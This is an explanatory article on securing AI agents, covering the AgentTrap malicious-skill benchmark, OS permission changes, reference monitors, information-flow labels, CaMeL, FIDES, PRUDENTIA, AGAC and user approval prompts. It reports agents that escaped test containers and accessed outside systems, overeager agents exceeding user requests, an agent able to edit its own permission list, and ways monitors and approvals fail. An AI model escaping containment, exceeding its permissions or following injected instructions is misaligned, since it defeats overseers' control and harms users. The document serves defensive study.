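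AgentTrap tests what agents do with a malicious skill after the user has installed it. In each of its 91 malicious and 50 harmless tasks, the user asks for something ordinary, such as editing a document. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill marketplace, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding harmful behaviour to popular, harmless skills. They tested every model with a minimal set of tools and most of the models again inside a full host agent. They counted an attack as successful only if the record of the run contained evidence of a kind they had specified beforehand.

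| Model | Attacks that succeeded, minimal tools | Attacks the agent refused, minimal tools | Attacks that succeeded, full host agent | Attacks the agent refused, full host agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 30 | 33 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | 27 | 1 | 72 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 0 | 64 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 | 0 | 54 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 5 | – | – |

In the remaining runs, the agent never reached the attack, left no evidence of it or produced an unclear result. The host agent was Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's. The researchers also tried OpenClaw with two other models, but they don't treat those results as reliable because it ran so unstably.

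Sonnet refused many more attacks in Claude Code than with minimal tools, but more attacks also succeeded. Among runs that ended in a success or a refusal, the attack succeeded in 17 of 47 (36%) with minimal tools and 33 of 89 (37%) in Claude Code. The fuller host agent seems to have exposed Sonnet to more of the attacks without much changing how well it resisted them. Haiku's jump from 27 to 72 is harder to interpret, because 56 of its 91 runs with minimal tools were inconclusive.

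The agents did worst when the harmful step looked like normal setup work, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a service. Scanning skills before installation caught some of the attacks. The best existing scanner flagged 50 of the 91 malicious skills, and the antivirus service VirusTotal flagged none. The researchers' own scanner, which uses a language model to read each skill, flagged 80 of them, but also 2 of the 50 harmless skills. The team that wrote the scanner's instructions also built most of the attacks, so it may do less well against attacks by other people.

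These models are several versions old. AgentTrap chose its attacks to cover many kinds of harm, so the rates don't predict how often a user will meet a bad skill. It also replaced each host agent's own way of running commands with a controlled one, so the results show how often an agent attempts the harmful step. A real sandbox would stop some of those attempts. For example, blocking network access would stop a skill from sending files away, but a sandbox that lets the agent edit a project would also let a skill corrupt it.

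### What Apple, Microsoft and Google provide

On a Mac, the broadest file permission is Full Disk Access, which bypasses most of the system's privacy controls. An app with this permission can read mail, messages and browsing history. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's plug-in for Apple's Messages app requires Full Disk Access during setup. OpenAI says the messages stay on the computer by default, but the privacy company Proton pointed out that the plug-in can also access messages from people who never use ChatGPT.

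Apple warned about such requests on 2 October 2026 (Bell, 2026, *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*). It said that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose private data without users fully understanding the risk, and that more capable and autonomous agents would make this worse (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*). Apple also said that the permission exists so that backup apps can work. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called that "nonsense" because the apps with this permission on his own Mac included launchers, a news reader and a game, but he agreed with Apple about agents.

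The new controls arrived in November in a test version of macOS 27.3. According to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), when a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button now lets them choose particular folders. To grant full access, the user has to click a button labelled "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately and enter a password.

Apple also changed the permission that lets one app control others, which an agent could use to read the user's mail on screen in the Mail app without opening any mail files. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that users can limit the controlling app to chosen apps and make it ask each time, and that an indicator appears while it controls another app. The changes apply only to new requests, so an agent that already had Full Disk Access keeps it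 until the user withdraws it.

Tsai, a Mac software developer, found two gaps. An app couldn't tell the system which folders it needed, so it had to tell the user, who then had to find those folders in the settings. There was also no read-only option. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) describes a December beta that addresses the first gap with Private Folders, a feature that lets an app request particular sensitive folders.

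macOS 27 had already made two less visible changes, which Tsai describes in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. It moved the user's privacy settings to a place where an attacker with Full Disk Access can't edit them. It also began to protect the data folders of some apps that don't run in a sandbox, including Firefox. Firefox's folder holds the browser's session cookies, so this closes one route by which a program could borrow the user's accounts.

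Windows' support for agents is controlled by a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default. Komando (2026), in *AI apps want the keys to your computer*, says turning it on lets agents work in the Documents, Desktop, Downloads and Pictures folders. That keeps them away from much of the system, but for many people those four folders contain most of the files they would mind losing. A user who chose a single folder in Cowork would expose far less.

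Phones isolate apps more strictly than computers do, with Apple's iOS and Google's Android both running every app in its own sandbox. Android gives each app a separate user ID, so the file permissions that separate people on a computer separate apps on the phone. An agent on a phone generally can't open a banking app's files and has only the access that the other app or the system offers. The sandbox protects data on the phone, but it doesn't protect mail that an agent reaches through a connector in the cloud.

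### Will capable models break out?

A model capable enough to be useful may also be able to escape its container, as OpenAI's research agents did before they breached Hugging Face. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had accessed three organizations' systems during security tests, through an internet connection they weren't supposed to have. As in OpenAI's case, the tests ran without some of the safeguards in the company's products.

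If the connection was already open, Claude didn't need to get past a barrier, so the Anthropic case is mainly evidence of a faulty set-up. The OpenAI case supports the objection more strongly, because the models exploited a flaw to reach the internet. Anthropic's experience suggests using established components and writing as little new code as possible at the boundary. But those components are trusted largely because they have withstood human attackers, and a model might find a flaw that people have missed.

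A careful design can limit what Claude would gain from an escape. Claude can't take a token from the VM if the token never enters it, and a token that lasts a single session soon becomes useless. Using several layers of isolation also helps. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the VM's kernel, so they would still work if Claude gained full control inside the VM.

The possibility of escape also doesn't justify relying on the model instead. An instruction in the system prompt is unlikely to stop a model that is willing to break out of a sandbox to finish a task. Data can leave without an escape, too. Anthropic says that two of its most instructive incidents were the prompt that its employee pasted and the uploads to an attacker's account. In both, the data could leave by a permitted route.

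## What can a check on each action add?

A sandbox can close a route, but it can't distinguish good uses of an open route from bad ones. A reference monitor, the component outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action, checks the action as well as the route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires complete mediation, which means that no request can take effect without passing this check.

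A monitor has to cover every route through which an agent can act, and developers can easily miss one. A monitor that checks only the mail connector, for example, will miss any mail sent from a signed-in browser. The monitor can have several parts, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for network traffic, as long as together they cover every route. Browsers are hard to cover because the same kind of click can open a message or delete it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the web requests that clicks produce, using information from each site's developers about what the requests do.

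The agent must also have no way to change the monitor or its policy. The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, which included the list of commands it could run without asking, so an injected instruction could cause unauthorized code to run on a programmer's machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends preventing the agent from changing such a file and having a person approve every change.

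### One action, from proposal to result

Suppose the model has read Ana's mail and Friday's calendar and is ready to reply. With a monitor in place, the last step of the task goes like this:

1. The model proposes a call to the mail tool, with Ana's address and a text offering two times on Friday afternoon.
2. The host agent parses the proposal and passes it to the monitor instead of the mail connector.
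3. The monitor compares the tool, the recipient and the text with the policy. It may also use records of where each of these came from.
4. If the policy permits the call, the host runs it with the user's access token.
5. If not, nothing reaches the mail service. The host tells the model about the refusal, and the model can try another way or ask the user.

How much the check achieves depends on whether the policy describes tools or effects. A rule about a tool might allow the agent to send mail, while a rule about an effect might allow it to send Friday's free times to Ana. Wei and Xiong define an effect as an action on a resource, with its recipients and, where relevant, an amount such as a sum of money.

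| Proposed action | Rule on the tool: "may send mail" | Rule on the effect: "may send Friday's free times to Ana" |
|---|---|---|
| Send Ana two free times | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send Ana the times and the reason for a hospital visit | Allowed | Refused |
| Send the free times to the stranger | Allowed | Refused |
| Post the free times in a work chat | Refused | Refused |

The effect rule is closer to what the user asked for but harder to enforce. A program can compare the recipient with Ana's address because the recipient is a separate field in the call. The hospital visit is mentioned somewhere in the message text, possibly in words that don't appear in the calendar. To refuse that message, the monitor has to track what information went into it.

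### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, labels data and keeps the labels attached as the system uses it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents, using two kinds of label. A sensitivity label lists the people who may read an item. A trust label records whether an outsider could have influenced the item.

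For the request about Ana, the labels might be:

| Data | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Ana's address, from the user's contacts | The user and Ana | Trusted |
| Ana's message | The user and Ana | Untrusted |
| Friday's free times | The user and Ana | Trusted |
| Details of Friday's appointments | The user | Untrusted |
| The stranger's message | The user and the stranger | Untrusted |

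Ana may read the free times because the user asked the agent to send them to her. The appointment details are untrusted because anyone can send the user an invitation.

When the system makes a new item *z* from two others, *x* and *y*, it gives *z* their combined label. The usual notation is:

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The symbol ⊔ is called a join. For sensitivity, it keeps only the people who may read both inputs, so readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*). For trust, the result is trusted only if both inputs are.

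The policy for sending mail should then allow a message only if every recipient is a permitted reader of the text, and both the decision to send and the recipient's address come from trusted data. The text itself can be untrusted, since a reply usually depends on the message it answers.

The reply to Ana draws on her message (she can only do the afternoon) and on the free times:

{user, Ana} ∩ {user, Ana} = {user, Ana}

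Ana is in the result, the address comes from the user's contacts, and the user asked for the reply. The monitor allows it.

Now suppose the stranger's message leads the model to propose sending a copy to the stranger. The text has the same permitted readers, and the stranger isn't one of them. The address and the idea of sending it also came from an untrusted message. The call fails both conditions, and either failure is enough to refuse it.

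The labels also catch the mistake when there is no attacker. If the reply mentions the hospital appointment, its readers become {user, Ana} ∩ {user} = {user}, and the monitor refuses to send it to Ana. The same policy stops a stranger who gives no instruction but says that Ana has a new address, because that address is untrusted, but it would also refuse a new address that Ana really did send.

Labels protect only the parts of an action that the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an email whose recipient address comes from an untrusted message. The address correctly keeps its untrusted label, but the policy checks only the subject and body, so it allows the call.

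### How labels pile up

The host generally can't identify which data went into each part of a call proposed by a language model, although the example assumed that it could. The model calculates its output from the whole session, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the labels of everything in the input.

In the running task, the session holds both Ana's message and the stranger's. The permitted readers of anything the model writes are therefore:

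{user, Ana} ∩ {user, stranger} = {user}

After two emails, the agent can't write to anyone but the user. Everything in the call is also now untrusted, even Ana's address, which the model copied correctly from the contacts. The monitor therefore blocks the reply the user asked for. This problem is known as label explosion, and it gets worse as tasks get longer.

Costa and colleagues measured how much the checks reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks without checks and 20.0% with them. In banking, the rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

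Two kinds of controlled exception can restore some of this. Endorsement lets the system treat an untrusted item as trusted for a stated purpose, for instance after the user has looked at it. Declassification releases a sensitive item to someone who couldn't otherwise receive it. Both allow something the policy would otherwise block, so someone with authority has to approve each exception, or a rule has to define it in advance. A digital signature can help by proving that a document came from a known colleague, but it can't show that the contents are safe.

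Researchers are also looking for more precise labels. One approach works out which earlier messages influenced the model's answer, then generates the answer again from those alone. Another changes or removes an input and measures how the proposed actions change. A more practical approach, used by Costa and colleagues and in the two related systems below, is to keep most untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

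### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, has two models and an interpreter, a program that executes code step by step. It builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the request about Ana, the steps would be roughly these:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but none of the mail. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: fetch Ana's message, find out when she is available, read Friday's calendar, work out the free times and send them.
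2. The interpreter starts to run the plan and calls the tools itself.
3. When the plan needs someone to read Ana's message, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns a value in a fixed form, such as "afternoon".
4. The interpreter stores the value with a record of its sources and permitted readers. These records are called capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short program examines the tool, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns a decision to allow or deny.

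A hostile message can mislead the quarantined model, but it can't add a step to the plan. At most it changes a value, and the policy then determines where that value may go. GAAP, the privacy system that hides a user's data from the model provider, divides the work in a similar way.

CaMeL's protection assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so a harmful prompt that the user pastes in can shape the plan itself. Tallam and Miller (2025) raise this problem in *Operationalizing CaMeL* and note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer. A summary could therefore repeat a hostile instruction to the user, who might follow it. They also discuss side channels, which reveal information indirectly. For example, if a plan contacts a website once for each of Friday's appointments, the site's owner can learn how many there are by counting the requests, without receiving any calendar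 data.

The privileged model also fixes the plan before the agent reads the mail. The plan can include branches for different cases, but Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that it can't depend on what the tools return along the way. If Ana replies that the user should book through a form on her team's website, the plan may have no step for that. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that such dependence on data was the main limit. The planner has to write branches for what the screen might show and what could go wrong, and a vague request requires many more of them.

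*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo while keeping comparable task performance. "Comparable" seems generous, since Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's task completion rate at 67%, and Kolluri and colleagues say that defences of this type have cut completion by up to 30%. Running two models also takes longer and costs more. Tallam and Miller estimate from GPT-4's speed that having the quarantined model read ten emails could add more than ten seconds.

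CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they don't cover rules about a whole task. For example, a user might want the agent to tell the other guests whenever it moves a meeting. The agent breaks this rule if it moves the meeting and finishes without telling them, even though each call is allowed on its own. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension turns the plan into a map of possible steps and checks every path through it before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. Because the map simplifies loops, the check may reject some safe plans.

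### FIDES: hide the text until the model needs it

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. It uses labels to decide what the planning model sees:

1. Each tool result arrives with labels on its fields. If a field's label is more restrictive than that of the session so far, the host stores the field and shows the model only a name for it, such as "body of message 1".
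2. The model can pass this name to a tool. The host substitutes the real text, so the agent can forward a message that the planning model has never read.
3. If the task requires information from the text, the model can put a question to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another named item with the combined label.
4. If the planning model has to see the text itself, it can open the item. The whole session then takes on the item's label, which restricts what the agent may do afterwards.
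5. Before every tool call, the host checks the labels against the policy.

The design also allows an exception for very short answers. The model could ask whether Ana wants the morning or the afternoon and accept only one of those two words. Hostile text in the message could at most switch one answer to the other, which is one bit of information. A policy may allow that much outside influence on an action while blocking a free-form answer from the same message.

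Costa and colleagues prove that a planner with this kind of tracking can prevent secret data from flowing directly to places where an outsider could see it. The proof doesn't cover what people infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the user tells the agent to email Ana only if there is no hospital appointment on Friday. Ana could learn something from not getting an email, even though no calendar data reached her. Blocking such indirect flows too would forbid most useful actions once the agent had read anything private.

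FIDES also treats system messages and tool descriptions as trusted, so it doesn't protect against a connector whose operator rewrites a description after approval. Its protection also depends on correct labels. In the tests, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That gave them a clear baseline, but a developer labelling a real mailbox doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

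With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined and rejected them. They didn't count attacks that only altered a text, or actions that the policy allowed. So no attack broke the chosen policy, but a user could still receive a misleading summary.

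The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the agent completed 84% of tasks with no protection, 42% with the checks alone and 50% with FIDES. Some of the drop was intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want it to do. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names of stored items or opened them unnecessarily. With FIDES, the agent completed 68% of the travel tasks using o1, a stronger model, compared with 41% using GPT-4o.

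### PRUDENTIA: tell the planner about the rules

The planning model in FIDES doesn't know the policy, so it may open an untrusted message early and find later that it can't send anything. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, changes this in three ways:

1. It tells the model what each tool's policy requires and what label the session currently has.
2. Before opening a stored item, the model must state why it needs the text and which tool calls it expects to make next.
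3. The model can then ask the user to endorse the item, or open it without endorsement and accept the restrictions.

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten chores, each requiring a protected action. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten actions, whereas if the user endorses the email first, the agent can do them without asking again. Endorsement would also make any hostile line in the email trusted, so the user has to judge the whole email correctly.

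If the agent only has to show the user some text, it can skip the endorsement. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent exception for private data. Its designers considered one but decided that whether to release something private depends too much on the particular case, so the user approves each such action separately.

They also argue that earlier studies compared unlike things, testing the protected agents without human help but letting the unprotected ones act as if a person had approved everything. The following results, with GPT-5 on AgentDojo, show the two situations separately. The last column gives the total number of approvals across all the tasks the agent completed.

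| Agent | Completed, unlimited approvals | Completed, no approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, asks only when the label check fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With a capable model, label checks can enforce the policy with fewer interruptions, but the reduction depends on how well the model plans. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and needed three times as many approvals as FIDES. Security didn't depend on planning in the same way, because the label check determined when the agent had to ask for approval.

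On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, and it needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which requires the agent to read what strangers have written. This made the tasks especially easy for a system that hides such text.

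With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA also cost roughly four to ten times as much per AgentDojo task as the ordinary agent that used labels, though the researchers hadn't tried to reduce the cost. They also assumed that when the agent asked a person for approval, the person would always stop an attack.

### Would such checks have stopped real attacks?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies which established security principles each of eleven published attacks on agents violated. The paper's summary table doesn't quite match its descriptions of the cases, so counts from both appear here.

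| Principle violated | Attacks, by the summary table | Attacks, by the case descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Protection of trusted parts from tampering | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | 1 |

The table and the descriptions differ in three cases. The description of SpAIware, the attack on ChatGPT's memory, lists a failure of least privilege that the table omits. The description of an attack on the code editor Cursor lists failures of mediation and tamper protection that the table also omits. For OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, the table includes human error but the description doesn't.

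Controlling information flow comes first on either count. In the Operator case, the agent was signed in to one website and copied the user's personal details from it to a page the attacker controlled. The boundary between the two sites failed. A label on the details could have stopped the transfer even if nobody recognised the hostile text. The paper recommends this kind of control rather than a prompt at every new page, but acknowledges that building one for such agents is still an open problem.

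Claude Code required approval for most commands that could contact unknown addresses, but mistakenly allowed one to run without it, which could expose secrets from a programmer's machine. A more accurate list of which commands need approval would have closed this gap. A rule that the secrets may not leave the machine would also have covered commands that nobody thought to list, provided that the monitor checked every outgoing route.

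The eleven cases aren't a representative sample. Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the earlier version by Christodorescu and colleagues, published ten of them, and most involve stolen data, which helps explain why information flow appears so often. The paper also assigns the principles after the fact. It doesn't rebuild the products with the missing controls and repeat the attacks.

### A model as the reviewer

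Fixed rules can't judge everything a user cares about, so another option is to have a language model review each proposed action. Claude Code's auto mode does this, alongside ordinary permission rules and an optional sandbox. Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted, which means it misses about 17%. It is still useful for a programmer who would otherwise run the agent without any review.

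A fixed rule against deleting files blocks every deletion that passes through it, wanted or not. A model reviewing each action can tell that "clean up my drafts" covers an old draft and probably not a signed contract. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the main difference between such a model and a conventional monitor is that developers can in principle prove that the monitor's code enforces a stated policy. They can't do this for the model because there is no precise statement of which actions it should allow after which events.

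Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* for combining fixed rules with a model's judgement. Fixed rules alone can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from telling an approved one too much, and a model's judgement alone offers no firm limit. They propose running a separate program, called a sidecar, alongside each agent. All the agent's outgoing requests and messages pass through the sidecar, which can allow, edit or refuse them, or ask the user. It handles clear cases by fixed rules and sends the others for a review of their context.

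For that review, Tran and colleagues draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A medical detail may be appropriate in a health app but not in a restaurant booking. For the keyboard sale in which Muse gave away Matt Robb's address, one norm might be that a buyer receives the seller's address only after the seller has confirmed the collection. Tran and colleagues want to turn such norms into checks that the sidecar can run. They describe a reference design but report no tests of it.

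If the reviewer runs after the fixed rules and can only refuse actions they permit, its mistakes can't give the agent more access. If it can also grant exceptions to those rules, an attacker who deceives it can get any exception it is able to grant.

### From a wish to a policy

The discussion so far has assumed that someone has already written the correct policy. But the user said only "reply to her with the times I'm free on Friday". In terms that a program can check, the policy has to specify which Ana "her" refers to, whether lunch counts as free time, whether the agent may copy in Ana's assistant, and whether it may send a second message if Ana asks a question.

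*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets a demanding standard for this step. The user's words and the formal policy should lead to the same decision about every action, in every situation that the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the words themselves are ambiguous. The paper divides the difficulty into three open problems:

- **Meaning.** The system needs definitions for words such as "sensitive" and "trusted", which users rarely provide.
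- **Checking.** Any automatic comparison between words and policy can make mistakes. Restricting the kinds of rule that a policy may contain could make the comparison more reliable.
- **Translation.** The program that writes the policy should come with a limit on how far the result can differ from the request, and should be able to update the policy as the task changes.

Most existing systems leave the translation to an unverified model, but Nikolaou and colleagues add a partial check. A model turns the request into requirements from a fixed list of types, and an ordinary program rejects any that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. The program would catch a requirement that mentions a nonexistent calendar tool, but not one that permits mail to the wrong Ana.

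A policy that is too strict stops the agent, so the user notices. But if the policy is too loose, the task may succeed as usual, and the mistake shows only when something goes wrong.

### AGAC: proofs about effects

Wei and Xiong (2026) propose Agentic Access Control (AGAC), an attempt to state what a complete system of checks would guarantee. Before the agent starts, a grant lists the effects the task is allowed to have, with conditions such as an expiry time or a spending limit. Each connected service publishes a signed effect contract listing everything a given call could do, including passing data to other companies.

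Let *C* be the set of effects that the grant permits. For a call *c*, let *κ*(*c*) be the effects in the contract, and let *E*(*c*) be the effects that actually occur. The monitor allows the call only if *κ*(*c*) ⊆ *C*. If the contract is complete, *E*(*c*) ⊆ *κ*(*c*). It follows that:

*E*(*c*) ⊆ *κ*(*c*) ⊆ *C*

The grant therefore permits every effect that occurs. In the running example, *C* contains the disclosure of Friday's free times to Ana. The contract for sending a copy to the stranger would include a disclosure to the stranger, which isn't in *C*, so the monitor would refuse the call. The stranger's message can't enlarge *C*, because grants arrive through a separate, signed channel. But if the user had permitted messages to any colleague, text in the mail could still influence which colleague the agent wrote to.

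Another of the five theorems concerns shared limits, such as two agents that could each buy the same ticket. Before either agent pays, a common ledger reserves the amount, and it refuses any reservation that would break this condition:

reserved + spent ≤ budget

If the budget covers only one ticket, the second agent's reservation fails. A request repeated after a lost connection uses the same identifying key as the original, so it doesn't count as a new purchase.

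The proofs are short, and most of the difficulty lies in meeting their assumptions, which are that the contracts are true, every effect passes a monitor, and the ledger is available and accurate. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that contracts for outside services would have to be pieced together from descriptions, tests and observed behaviour. They specify the system and propose ways to measure it, but haven't measured one in use, so there are no figures for its cost, its speed or how many ordinary tasks it would block.

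Connected services would also have to change. Neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has standard fields for the labels and rules that AGAC needs to pass from one system to another. AGAC also forbids any call without a known contract, so an agent that followed it strictly today would have to refuse calls to most of the services its user had connected.

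## Does asking the user for approval work?

When a policy doesn't settle whether an agent may act, the host can ask the user instead of refusing the call. Many products ask about routine calls too. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. An approval prompt can stop an action that a deceived model proposed, because a person makes the decision instead of the model. But this works only if that person understands the prompt and is still reading prompts when a harmful action comes up for approval.

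### When the agent asks

| When the user decides | In the request about Ana | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | "Send this reply to Ana?" | The user sees too many prompts to read them |
| Once, for a kind of action | "Let the agent send mail to colleagues?" | The approval covers messages the user didn't foresee |
| Only when an action breaks a rule | "This reply mentions a hospital visit. Send it anyway?" | The rule misses a bad action, so no prompt appears |

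Michael and Roesner distinguish systems that ask the user to judge every action from systems that ask only after an automatic check finds a violation. A careless user can approve a bad action in either kind of system, but prompts that appear only for violations are less frequent and can show the user what is wrong.

Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the coding agent Devin as an example. A plan is easier to read than twenty separate commands, but the user approves it before the agent has read the user's email, so the plan may not specify what the agent will write.

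### What a prompt has to show

To judge the reply to Ana, the user needs to see the full address, the exact text and any attachments. Many prompts show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes permission prompts in ChatGPT's Actions feature and in the agent Manus that give no context. Most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line.

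Users may learn very little from an approval prompt even when it shows the command accurately. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 31 of which involved uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it, not only whether it was permitted.

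Even a full description of one action can fail to show the combined effect of a series of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents an approval prompt that links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows what they do together. When Shane Mac's agent was about to post its monthly report in Slack, such a prompt could have shown that the figures came from his personal bank accounts.

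The approval prompt should also reach the user without passing through the model. If the model writes the description of the action, a stranger whose email has influenced the model can influence the description too. The description might correctly say that the agent is sending a report to the user's boss but leave out a second recipient, so the user would approve sending it without knowing who else would receive it.

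Kodathala and colleagues take their remedy from European payment rules. When someone approves an online payment, they must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes. The team's system applies the same idea to agents:

1. A gateway on a separate machine receives the proposed call and turns it into a standard description of its effects.
2. The gateway's own code draws the prompt from that description. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
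3. The user approves on a phone, which signs a fingerprint of the description.
4. The gateway runs the stored call once, and nothing else.

The tests used simulated approvers and 15 language models, but no people. When a simulated approver compared the prompt with the task, false descriptions succeeded 54% of the time if the agent wrote the prompt and 3% if the gateway did. The language models caught 98% of attacks when the gateway wrote the prompt, up from 30% when the agent did. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

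Asking for approval on a phone made no measurable difference compared with having trusted code display the prompt on the agent's own machine. The phone would matter more if an attacker controlled that machine. The gateway also did little to counter repeated requests. When the agent flooded a simulated human with them, it still obtained approval 45% to 60% of the time.

### How often users say yes

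Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. Security researchers call this approval fatigue.

The 93% figure alone doesn't show fatigue. Most of the requests were probably harmless steps in work the programmer had asked for, and an attentive user would approve those. If 2% of requests were bad, someone with perfect judgement could approve 98% of them. To know whether prompts protect anyone, we need to know how often people approve bad requests, and we can't get that from the overall rate.

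The sandbox cuts prompts by 84%, so a user who used to see 100 would now see 16. Most of the other actions run within the sandbox's limits. This helps even if the user reads the remaining 16 no more carefully, provided someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

Anthropic also found that experienced users let actions run without an approval prompt about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Experienced users may have learned which steps are safe and prefer to step in when the agent goes off course. Anthropic acknowledges that this requires someone who is watching and has the technical knowledge to notice a problem. It suits a programmer at a screen better than the owner of a personal agent that answers mail overnight, because the owner can't stop an email after the agent has sent it.

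Some people switch approval prompts off. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users chose because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

### Testing people with unrequested actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how often people approve actions they didn't ask for. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel tasks. Of the assistant's 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary for those tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

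One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a language model first reviewed the actions, allowed eight and referred ten to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | User decides every action | Model reviews first | User sets rules first |
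|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The first group approved 94.1% of the necessary actions. Suppose Claude Code's users behaved in the same way and 2% of their prompts were for unwanted actions. Their overall approval rate would be:

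(0.98 × 94.1%) + (0.02 × 40.3%) ≈ 93.0%

Users who refused every unwanted action and approved 94.9% of the rest would have the same rate:

(0.98 × 94.9%) + (0.02 × 0%) ≈ 93.0%

The 2% is an assumption, and programmers may judge commands better than Yan's participants judged the assistant's actions. But the calculation shows that Anthropic's figure is compatible with both excellent supervision and users letting through two in five unwanted actions.

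In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people still approved almost half. Even perfect detection therefore offers limited protection if the only response is to ask users for approval, because they often give it.

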